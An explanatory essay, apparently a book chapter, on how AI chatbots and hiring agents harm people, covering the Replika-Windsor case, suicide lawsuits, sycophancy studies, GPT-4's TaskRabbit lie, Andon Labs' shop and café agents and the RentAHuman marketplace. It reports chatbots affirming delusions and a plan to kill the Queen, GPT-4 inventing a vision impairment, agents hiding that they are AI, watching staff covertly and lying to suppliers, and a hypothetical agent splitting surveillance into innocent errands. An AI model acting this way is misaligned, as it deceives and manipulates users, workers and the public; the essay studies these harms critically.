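On Christmas Day 2021, police found Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told them he was there to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created in the chatbot app Replika. According to RNZ (2023), he chatted with it almost every night from 8 to 22 December. When he told the chatbot his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied, "That's very wise". *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years* (Lee, 2023) reports that when he asked whether he had to try, it told him he did. Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a psychiatric hospital.

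The chatbot almost certainly didn't give Chail the idea of killing the Queen. *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II* (Melley, 2023) reports that he said he had thought about the assassination since adolescence. The judge noted that in September 2021 he was searching online for information about Christmas and Sandringham, another royal residence. His first message about being an assassin came later, on 5 December, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence* reports that the judge thought the idea, the equipment and the research all came before Chail became mentally unwell.

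Sarai may still have strengthened his resolve. According to AIPressRoom's *A Chatbot Encouraged Him to Kill the Queen. It's Just the Beginning*, the judge agreed with a psychiatrist that Chail's loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts made him vulnerable to its encouragement. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* makes the stronger claim that the judge found the encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, though it also wrongly places the break-in at Buckingham Palace. Melley reports that Sarai was the only one Chail had told. A friend might have argued with him or called the police. We can't know whether he would have climbed the wall without the chatbot.

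Nothing in the messages suggests that killing the Queen was the chatbot's goal or a means to another goal. The chatbot seems to have responded to Chail's plan much as a supportive companion would respond to any ambition. That makes the attack a side effect, but it is hard to say whether the chatbot foresaw it. Chail had described the plan plainly, so the information was in the text the model was responding to. The messages don't show whether the model used that information to predict what he would do, because that depends on its internal workings.

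### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

Many families claim that chatbots contributed to a death. The parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI in August 2025, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. That November, lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a minor, four of whom had died by suicide. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that records allegations against companies, lists all of these cases as ongoing.

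More cases followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three new suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

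*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, eight state attorneys general had just sued the company, mainly for claiming that its products were safe. Florida had sued in June. A California court proceeding had combined many of the private cases. The suits were still pending, so their claims remain allegations.

A lawsuit can bring out evidence that outsiders rarely see, such as full conversations and internal warnings. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal person, which is a serious failure whatever happened afterwards, but it can't show on its own that the person would otherwise have lived. Some people turn to chatbots because they are already in despair, and lawyers choose cases with shocking transcripts, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often chatbots cause harm.

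The harms the plaintiffs describe differ in whether anyone intended or foresaw them. According to the states, OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to increase use of its product and make people dependent on it. If so, the company chose dependency as a means. The deaths would be side effects, and the alleged internal warnings bear on whether anyone foresaw them. Approval may have played no part in some cases. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents claim that their daughter died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. If they are right, this looks like plain error, and the harm was an unforeseen side effect.

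### How many users are at risk?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that, in a given week, about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

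These figures show how many vulnerable people a sycophantic model could reach. A fault that affected one in a hundred of those 1.2 million people would affect 12,000 of them every week. But the figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because some people in any population this large will be suicidal in a given week, and OpenAI gives no comparison with similar people who don't use a chatbot. OpenAI also acknowledges that the signs are so rare that small errors in detection can greatly change the estimates.

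OpenAI also said that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%. This suggests that a developer can do a lot about the problem once it measures it, though OpenAI was grading its own model against its own guidelines. Safeguards have been particularly weak in long conversations, the kind an isolated person is likely to have. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards to stay reliable in those conversations.

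Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for signs of a harm they call disempowerment, which they define as having false beliefs about reality, making judgements that don't reflect one's own values, or acting against those values. They used software to classify the conversations without showing anyone the users' messages.

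About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The usual mechanism was sycophancy; invented facts were much rarer. For example, users said they were being watched or had a divine mission, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In about one conversation in 2,100, there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In about one in 5,600, there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. Many of these people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

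The true rates could be higher, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. But the study can't establish that Claude caused the beliefs. Many users arrived with a suspicion and asked Claude to confirm it. Signs of harm were more common among vulnerable users, which could mean they are easier to mislead, or that they bring more distorted beliefs to the conversation. The researchers also saw only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't compare a person's beliefs before and after weeks of use.

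These cases are hard to grade for the same reason. Harm was clearly not the goal, but a transcript can't show whether a user's false belief helped to earn the model's reward or whether the reward came only from agreeing with the user. To see whether training gives models an incentive to disempower users, Sharma and colleagues had a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, choose among Claude's replies to 360 invented prompts. Choosing more selectively didn't reduce the share of disempowering replies or raise it much. This suggests that training with such a preference model doesn't push strongly towards disempowerment, but doesn't reliably prevent it either.

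More worryingly, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often including expressions of regret. A thumbs-down button can therefore pick up harm that users notice during the conversation, but it misses harm they discover later. The customer who quits his job because the bookshop's assistant praised his novel will probably press thumbs up, and the supplier may have trained several new versions on that rating by the time he receives his first rejection from a publisher.

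## What happens when an AI agent hires people?

Unlike a chatbot that flatters its users, an agent that hires someone doesn't have to depend on that person's approval, because the worker also has pay as a reason to cooperate.

### The worker who asked if it was a robot

The best-known case is from early 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, tested whether OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 could gain resources and copy itself. In one task, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a kind of picture puzzle, and it asked a worker on the task marketplace TaskRabbit for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. The researchers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

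OpenAI described the test in the documentation it published with GPT-4 that March. GPT-4 couldn't operate a website, so a researcher passed its messages to TaskRabbit and brought back the replies, though many news reports made it sound as if the model had done everything alone. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell examined the testers' account later that year and pointed out that a human had also suggested using TaskRabbit. The model does seem to have come up with the excuse about eyesight itself.

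By Ward and colleagues' test, the worker's false belief was a means of getting the puzzle solved, because the model would have had no reason to claim poor eyesight if the worker had been certain to solve it anyway. The model's written reasoning supports this, since it included a plan to make up an excuse before the model gave one. But this was a single conversation that OpenAI offered as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often GPT-4 would have lied.

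The test is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced GPT-4 and agents can now do the researcher's part, from finding the worker to sending the payment.

### Bengt and the gym

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup with about ten employees, tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses. It previously worked with Anthropic on a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, where an agent called Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In 2026 Andon began testing agents that hire people.

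The first was Bengt, which the podcast Latent Space describes as Andon's internal office agent. Andon gave Bengt a computer with full internet access, a phone and a camera, and told it to get a gym assembled. Bengt had already built a business in a day, but it couldn't do physical work, so it looked online for someone to assemble the gym. A worker arrived by the end of the week. Bengt gave him instructions by phone, watched his progress through the camera, paid him ten times the minimum wage and left him an excellent review.

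Bengt didn't tell the worker that it was an AI or that it was watching him. When Andon's staff called him afterwards, he said he had already guessed that it was an AI because the caller sounded like a bot. He found it funny. Booking had been easy and he was paid quickly, and he said gig work was already fairly automated.

This is the most favourable case for AI employers, but it is only one case. The worker was speaking to the company that had just paid him very well, and nobody could ask the people who might have turned the job down. His good humour also doesn't settle whether the camera was acceptable, since a person can't object to being watched if he doesn't know about it. Andon regards both omissions as mistakes that it intends to prevent. It has not reported any reasoning behind them, so we can't tell whether Bengt kept quiet to get the gym built or whether disclosure never came up.

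### Luna's shop

Andon gave its next agent, Luna, the much bigger job of opening a store in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, where the company had signed a three-year lease on a shop. According to SFist (2026), the only conditions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna had a company credit card, internet access, an email account, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company as saying it let the agent "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

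The shop opened in April 2026, selling candles, prints, games and books. Luna had designed the brand, chosen the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It had also advertised for staff on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them a job after one call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Luna hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026), and by August it had hired three people in all.

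So an agent could recruit people for a real workplace using only an advert and a telephone, but running the workplace was harder. SFist reports that Luna forgot to schedule any staff for opening day. The Next Web dates the mistake to the following day, when Luna lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus 999 on the shop floor. When it tried to hire a painter for the shopfront, it picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because of a drop-down menu of locations. It couldn't reproduce its own logo, so the moon face on the merchandise and the mural came out slightly different each time.

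Andon paid for the toilet seat covers, but some of the mistakes affected other people. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, visited the shop and tried to buy two mugs. Customers order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline, and the employee on duty was not authorised to take payment. They exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Luna sent payment links that failed and contradictory instructions, and sometimes did not reply, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

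The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. One entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), makes the more serious complaints that Luna lied about its actions and watched its staff, and it counts both as harms that have already happened. Software writes these summaries, and they don't represent the OECD's official views, so the entry is weak evidence of how serious the conduct was. The monitoring may have begun as a side effect, because an agent that can see a shop only through its security cameras can hardly avoid seeing the people who work there. But it becomes a means to an end once the agent uses what it sees to manage them.

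SFist also ran a headline in April saying that Luna paid female employees less. With only two or three employees, a difference in pay could easily come from their hours or experience, so it can't establish a pattern. A larger employer that used the same agent for hundreds of people could check whether a pattern exists.

### Why the job advert did not mention an AI

Luna didn't always tell applicants that their manager would be an AI. According to Andon's website, as quoted by Good Morning America, Luna disclosed this "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it". Luna said that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants before they even read ...".

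Luna needed good staff for the shop to make money, and it expected fewer good applicants if the advert mentioned the AI. Nothing in this reason is hostile to the applicants. By that reasoning, Luna would have gained nothing by leaving the AI out if good applicants had been certain to apply anyway. Keeping them uninformed was a way to fill the jobs, and filling the jobs was a way to make a profit. A human recruiter who leaves the weekend shifts out of an advert is doing much the same thing.

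But knowing that the manager is an AI could deter applicants only if some of them would rather not work for one. Leaving that information out takes the decision away from those people until they think to ask, and few people applying to a shop would think to ask whether the manager is human.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 suitable people would answer a job advert that doesn't mention the AI, but only 12 would answer one that does. If the other eight all withdraw when they find out, Luna gains nothing by hiding the AI and wastes eight interviews. Hiding it helps only if some of the eight take the job anyway, because they find out too late, have already turned down other work, or don't want to search again. So an agent trying to keep staff for years has less reason to hide the AI than one trying to fill a rota by Friday, and the operator could reduce the incentive to hide it by judging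 the agent on how long people stay.

Luna's other reason, that candidates would be confused, is less convincing because one more sentence in the advert would have cleared that up.

Luna's explanation may also be wrong. Models learn to write job adverts from ones written by people, which don't say whether the manager is human because nobody needed to. Luna may have left the AI out for that reason and produced a sensible-sounding justification when someone asked. Andon could check this by rerunning the task with a note saying that local applicants are keen to work for an AI. If Luna then put the AI at the top of the advert, it had probably left it out before to avoid deterring applicants. If it still left the AI out, habit would be a better explanation.

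The shop's marketing gives some support to the first explanation. Andon Market's website describes it as "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and lists the newspapers that have written about it. The AI attracts curious visitors, and the website mentions it near the top. This isn't conclusive, since the newspapers had already revealed the secret by then.

Luna behaved better than GPT-4 in one respect, because by Andon's account it told the truth when asked directly whether it was an AI, while GPT-4 lied to the TaskRabbit worker. But answering truthfully only when asked doesn't protect applicants who suspect nothing, and they most need to know. The simplest remedy is for the operator to say in the job advert that an AI is doing the hiring, whether or not the law requires it. This works regardless of what Luna was thinking.

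### Mona's café

Andon's third agent, Mona, has run a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) notes that Andon again signed the lease. Mona uses Google's Gemini rather than Claude. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, the team told it to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details by itself and ask for any new tools it needed.

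Mona arranged contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits for handling food and for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* adds that Mona identified the need for a person to make the coffee. Mona advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. Hiring is an instrumental subgoal for an agent told to run a café, and nobody had to tell Mona to pay someone for the physical work it couldn't do itself.

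The baristas then had to deal with Mona's ordering mistakes. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid fresh tomatoes going off, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. These details come from Andon's own account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The coffee magazine Sprudge also lists 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits among the orders. Mona ordered too much bread on some days and missed the bakery's deadline on others, so the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu.

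Mona often messaged the baristas on Slack, a workplace chat service, outside their working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden. An agent can cause this kind of harm without any motive, because it doesn't have working hours itself and a message sent at 11 p.m. helps the café as much as one sent the next morning. An instruction to be "easygoing" evidently didn't prevent the messages. A rule that holds messages until the next shift starts would prevent them, and the café would lose very little.

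*AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), another computer-written entry in the OECD's database, contradicts itself by saying both that no direct harm has yet occurred and that the café has directly led to violations of labour rights. The first claim seems closer to what is known, since messages at night and a shelf of useless tomatoes are a mild imposition on the staff.

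The café's business began well and then declined. PYMNTS reported in May that it had boomed in its first two weeks, and the Associated Press, in a story carried by PBS, put early sales at more than $5,700, though it thought Mona was struggling to make a profit. Many of the customers had come to see the AI. A student told Euronews (2026) that she wanted to know what a future with AI managers might look like. By November most of these customers seem to have lost interest. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the cost of running the model matched or exceeded what the café took in.

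### Costs that do not reach the till

The agents were supposed to make a profit, so buying useless eggs and toilet seat covers was an error even by their own objective, and a better model might stop doing it. Other harms would remain even if the agents were more competent, because they fall on people whose interests aren't part of that objective. The café's accounts don't include a barista's evening, two weeks of a customer's emails or an applicant's lost chance to say no.

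The same is true of suppliers and officials, who never agreed to take part in an experiment. A bakery has to deal with Mona's erratic orders. An official has to read Mona's permit applications as carefully as anyone else's, and public money pays for that time. The time spent on careless orders and applications is trivial so far, but it would add up if thousands of operators used agents this way, and each operator would see only its own small share.

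An earlier Andon simulation, in which an agent managed a vending machine, suggests that greater skill at business could make some of this worse. According to Daily Sabah, the agent promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about its competitors' prices to get better terms. No real supplier lost money. But unlike the 120 eggs, the lie about prices was a means to profit, so greater skill at business would not remove it.

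### The August dismissal

On 14 August 2026 Andon announced that Luna had decided to fire one of its employees, which Andon believed was the first time an AI boss had done so. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Perrigo (2026) reported the firing in TIME, under the headline that Claude had been put in charge of human workers and had fired one.

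Luna had written a handbook when it set up the shop. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. But the handbook had disappeared from Luna's memory. Accounts from Andon and the press let us separate what Luna did from what the humans did.

| Step | Who took it |
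|---|---|
| Writing the attendance policy | Luna |
| Giving informal warnings and arranging extra training | Luna |
| Noticing that Luna had lost the policy, and telling it to search its memory | Andon |
| Asking whether the employee was "really the right fit" | Andon |
| Recommending a formal warning | Luna |
| Pointing out that Luna had already given warnings | Andon |
| Recommending dismissal | Luna |
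| Reviewing the recommendation and carrying it out | Andon |

Luna's first answer was a formal warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that it agreed to dismissal only after further prompting. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Andon as saying that Luna "needed a nudge from us", and adds that Luna thought a conversation was the best way to break the news, so a human had to do it. A more accurate headline would be "An AI recommended a dismissal after its operator had raised the question twice".

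The wording of the nudge matters because a manager who asks whether someone is really the right fit usually has an answer in mind, and a sycophantic model will tend to give it. Andon replayed the scenario with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more. If those replays included the same questions, the result may partly measure how readily a model picks up on the answer a question implies. A more informative test would give the models the handbook and the attendance record and ask only what should happen next, or ask how the shop might keep the employee. Reports also disagree about which Claude model was in charge at the time, which matters if weaker models are more reluctant. The Star names Opus 4.8, and The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6.

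The dismissal was not especially harsh. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the employee had also asked to buy snacks with the company card and bought them even after Luna withdrew its permission. Luna once told the employee to "STOP" leaving the shop, because nobody else was there to look after it. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, said a human manager would have fired this person much earlier. A colleague who still worked there told Pirate Wires that the dismissal hadn't unsettled him. He said the job was the easiest he had ever had, called his boss "a damn near non-entity", and was more worried that the shop wasn't making money.

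Luna's forgetfulness may still have hurt the employee it seemed to favour. The handbook required a formal warning after the third late arrival. With that warning, the employee would have known early that the job was at risk and had time to change. Instead, the employee got months of mild reminders from a manager that seemed not to mind, and then a review that ended in dismissal. Nobody intended this sequence, which happened because the agent's memory had a gap and a human eventually noticed it.

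If Luna recommended the dismissal to get the shop open on time, removing the employee was a means to that end and the lost wages were a side effect, as they usually are when a human manager fires someone. Luna then hurriedly recommended a replacement who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview appointment. Luna seems to have focused on filling the rota and much less on the people on it, though one hasty recommendation is weak evidence.

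Petersson is more worried about later models. He told Inc. magazine, in the report that The Star reprinted, that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals". Luna has since changed models at least once. A photograph that KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* published in December shows it running on Claude Fable 5.2. The trial therefore covers a series of models in one shop, and a result from April may not hold for the model that runs the shop now.

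### A company behind every agent

In all three trials the agent could fail without much risk to anyone, because Andon backed it. Luna's staff legally work for Andon, which guarantees their pay. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", the company wrote when the shop opened, adding "For now." Andon also signed both leases. An agent is not a legal person, so a human or company has to hold the lease and permits and employ the staff. This limits what an agent can do alone, but an operator who is willing to sign removes that limit.

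It is hard to judge from outside how independently the agents act. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, says that the agent makes most decisions without human input, including orders for tinned seafood and changes to the staff schedule, and asks "the Board" only when it meets obstacles such as broken tools. The Next Web concludes that every decision of consequence has followed a human prompt. Both accounts could be true if routine choices such as the seafood orders don't count as decisions of consequence. But as far as Andon has reported, Luna hired its first staff without anyone approving each step, and that was surely of consequence to the people it hired.

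Most of the evidence comes from Andon, which gains from attention. Barmann calls the shop a stunt with no clear purpose except as a marketing tool. On Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page, Andon tells investors that it is building organisations without humans in the loop and that the safety such humans provide "is a mirage". A humanlike boss that fires people helps promote that idea. Andon did publish the nudge, the lost handbook and the exploding eggs, and a company that only wanted to impress investors would have kept some of these to itself. But stories of failure are also good publicity, so Andon's openness about funny mistakes doesn't mean it would also report dull or damaging ones.

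There are also very few cases. One man assembled a gym, a handful of people have worked in a shop and a café, and one of them lost a job. These cases show that agents can find, hire, direct and pay people through ordinary websites, and that they may not disclose that they are AI. We can't tell from them how often workers would be harmed, or how an agent would treat workers if it paid them out of its own earnings.

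Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Andon announced in September that it was opening up its platform. An ordinary business using the platform would probably want its agent to make money, and no research company would guarantee its workers' pay.

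## Can paid workers tell what they are part of?

The people Andon Labs' agents hired could at least see the gym, shop or café their work was for. Someone who takes a single errand from a stranger online sees much less, often only a paragraph of instructions and a price.

### How a job on RentAHuman works

*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, built RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, in a day and a half and launched it in February 2026 with his co-founder, Patricia Tani. Workers sign up by listing their location, skills and hourly rate. Once an operator connects an agent to the site through a software interface, the agent can search the profiles and message workers directly. If nobody stands out, it can post a "bounty", a job that anyone may apply for.

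The listing gives the task, the pay, the number of workers wanted and the proof they must send. Once the requester chooses an applicant, the payment goes into escrow. The worker does the job and uploads the proof, typically a photo that records the time or place, and the requester approves it and releases the money. An agent can do everything the requester does here. *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* (Parolari, 2026) notes that the site's documentation also provides for a human to supervise and approve payments. People can also post jobs through the ordinary website, without an agent.

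Most of the jobs are small. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) mentions checking that a shop exists, and finding a tree that looks dry and watering it. The commentary is by an Iranian lawyer who signed up to see the site as a worker does.

### What requesters ask for

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, analyzes 303 public listings downloaded on 20 February 2026. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third paid under $10. Mehta and Deshkumar separately read every listing and decided whether it raised a security concern. Their agreement was strong, at 0.86 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

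They sorted the worrying listings into six categories, including fraud with online accounts, impersonation, gathering information about places or people, and fake activity on social media. These categories add up to 35 listings, or about 12% of the total. But elsewhere they count 51 abusive listings, about 17%, and they don't explain the difference.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Of the 12 listings in the information-gathering category, seven came from an automated system that had workers phone a public library, in at least one case to confirm its opening hours. Both researchers also flagged a job from an account called Clawdia, which wanted someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. The job could be part of something sinister, or someone's agent could have been arranging a joke for a friend. The researchers couldn't tell from the text,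 even with plenty of time and 302 other listings for comparison, and a worker deciding whether to apply is in a worse position.

Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules based on a listing's wording, its pay and the number of workers it sought. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and by the researchers' own labels only one of these was a false alarm. This is a good result for such crude rules, but the test was easy. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same listings. They also looked again at two borderline listings after the rules flagged them, and only then counted them as abusive. They did not count obvious tests or spam as false alarms. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, especially if requesters reworded them.

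The result shows that the site could have caught its most blatant abuse with very little effort. Mehta and Deshkumar found no sign that anyone was moderating it at the time, and some openly fraudulent listings stayed up until they ended. But a rule that screens listings works from the same text the worker sees, so it can stop a job that looks wrong, which a careful worker might also have turned down, but not one that looks innocent.

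A second, larger study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), examines what workers have to reveal. YeckehZaare collected listings on 31 May and kept 779 after removing advertisements and other posts that weren't jobs. All but one came from RentAHuman. Two people coded each listing, and a third settled disagreements. Requesters wanted some action in the physical world in 48.5% of the listings, photos in 37.1%, and evidence identifying the individual worker in 30.9%. In almost a quarter, the worker had to use or verify a personal account.

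So a worker may have to reveal their identity to a stranger without learning the stranger's. The site also turns some workers away when they register. When the lawyer who wrote for JURIST registered from Iran, he or she saw a notice that bounties were not available in that country.

### Was there an AI behind the job?

Mehta and Deshkumar looked at how each listing reached the site. People using the web page posted 204, and 99 (32.7%) came through the channels for software. YeckehZaare used the label that the site attaches to each requester. In his sample, 676 listings carried the label "human", 72 carried a label for an agent or bot, and 31 carried the label "other". The February data also included labels, so we can compare the two methods.

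| Listings | Sign that the requester was not a human | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 303 in February | Came through a channel for software | 32.7% |
| 303 in February | Label was anything but "human" | 1.0% |
| 779 in May | Label named an agent or bot | 9.2% |

The first two rows describe the same listings, but one figure is over thirty times the other. All 99 listings that arrived through a software channel were labelled "human", so a worker who relied on the label in February would have learned almost nothing from it.

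The channel is better evidence, but it shows only that software delivered the listing. If the bookshop owner wrote a job description herself and had a short program post it, the listing would count among the 32.7%. If her agent wrote the description and posted it by operating a web browser, the listing would count as human. Some February accounts behaved much like programs. One posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and others told workers to send results to an address that works only on the requester's own computer. A person could still have decided what those programs should post.

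Users or the platform supplied the labels in the May sample, and the public data provides no way to check them. The 72 listings labeled agent or bot came from only 20 displayed names, so a few busy accounts could shape any pattern. Of these listings, 75% involved physical action, compared with 44.7% of those labeled human. This would fit agents hiring people mainly for things the agents can't do themselves, but 30 of the 72 were research fieldwork. YeckehZaare treats the pattern as a hypothesis to test on new data.

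Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (2026), in the El País article *Hire a human*, that "most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents". The article also describes a worker who was paid $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The client was a Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to try out the site. Passers-by who believed the sign were wrong about who was paying, and the worker may have been wrong too.

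### Many profiles and few jobs

The site has had far more registered workers than jobs, although early publicity suggested that machines were hiring people in huge numbers. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* counted about 73,000 users and only a few dozen listings soon after the launch. By March, according to Becher, there were more than 590,000 workers and 11,300 bounties, and Tani said that people had completed upwards of 5,500 jobs. Even if each job had gone to a different person, fewer than one worker in a hundred would have had any work. The site's home page now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile is free to create and is little evidence that its owner has ever worked.

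The home page probably inflates the number of bounties as well, by counting each worker wanted as a separate bounty. In February it advertised 12,049 bounties, exactly the number of workers wanted across the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded. One listing might have places for 500 people to follow a social media account. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of these places that workers had filled, but the highest is about 2.5%.

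Even a job marked "completed" may not have paid anyone. Of 37 such listings, 35 showed no worker hired. The researchers suspect that some requesters collect the work during the application stage and then close the listing. They applied for a job, followed an Instagram page and sent a screenshot as instructed, and never received a reply or any money. This was only one attempt, and some requesters may have closed listings because they no longer needed anyone. In the May sample, requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 jobs.

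Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, spent two days looking for work on the site. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts that nobody contacted him, even at $5 an hour, so he began to apply for tasks. He got no answer about a $10 job listening to a podcast and tweeting about it. He then agreed to put up flyers for 50 cents each and took a cab to collect them, but the contact changed the meeting point during the ride and then told him the flyers weren't ready. Every task he tried turned out to be advertising for an AI startup.

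Rogers found out what his work was for, but he is a journalist and was looking into it. Someone who needs the money has less reason to investigate. The February listings drew a median of 29 applications each, and an applicant who first asks what a job is for may lose it to one who doesn't.

### One errand at a time

Pérez Colomé found a listing for a worker to go to the square in front of Porto's city hall, "walk slowly in circles" for ten minutes and record a video. The worker had to respect other people and keep clear of traffic and entrances. Somebody did this for €9. The listing gave no reason, so the worker could see that walking in a square was harmless but couldn't tell what the video was for. The requester may have wanted footage to train a vision system, been making an artwork, or been curious whether anyone would do it.

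A task can be harmless in itself and still contribute to harm. JURIST's commentary describes a hypothetical case in which someone uses an agent to learn another person's daily routine. The agent divides the job into small observations and gives each to a different worker, who reports one ordinary fact. Only the agent and its operator put the facts together. None of the listings in the two studies provides evidence of such a scheme, but one would be hard to find by reading listings, so its absence from the studies is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

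The bookshop's agent could do something similar on a small scale. It pays one worker to photograph the noticeboard of the café down the street, which shows when the next poetry reading begins. It pays another to stand near the café that evening and hand out cards falsely saying that the reading has moved to the bookshop. The photographer has done nothing unusual. The second worker is deceiving people without knowing it, and has no reason to doubt the card. Criminal law calls a person who unknowingly carries out part of a crime an innocent agent, though these two workers are probably not part of a crime.

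An agent can leave workers unaware of a job's purpose without intending to. A job that has to happen in three places at six o'clock needs three people, and each of them needs only one set of instructions. Most job listings are short and don't explain the client's plans. We can apply Ward and colleagues' test by supposing that every worker was certain to accept the job whatever its purpose. If the agent would then have explained the purpose, it had withheld it to get workers to accept, and their ignorance was a means. If it would still have left the purpose out, their ignorance was a side effect of writing a short listing, although workers see the same listing in both cases.

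Dividing a job among more people also creates more chances for somebody to notice its purpose. If each worker independently has a 2% chance of seeing what an errand is for, the chance that at least one of them will is about 18% with ten errands and 64% with fifty. This is some protection, but noticing doesn't stop the scheme unless the worker tells someone. A worker who becomes uneasy can withdraw without reporting it, and the requester can offer the errand to the next applicant.

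The site's operators are better placed than any worker to tell what a job is part of, because they can see all the jobs that come from one account. They could look for jobs that concern the same person or address, and so catch combinations that no single listing reveals. To do this they would need to know which accounts belong together, and display names are little help, since one account in the February data used three different names for its 20 listings. ForkLog reports that a flaw soon after the launch also let people impersonate other users, until the site came back a few hours later.

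Accurate AI labels would help workers less than one might hope, because a human fraudster and an AI agent can write identical instructions. Even with a reliable "AI" badge on the listing, the worker in Porto would not have known what the video was for. Workers would benefit more from the name of an operator they could look up and contact.

### People have done this without AI

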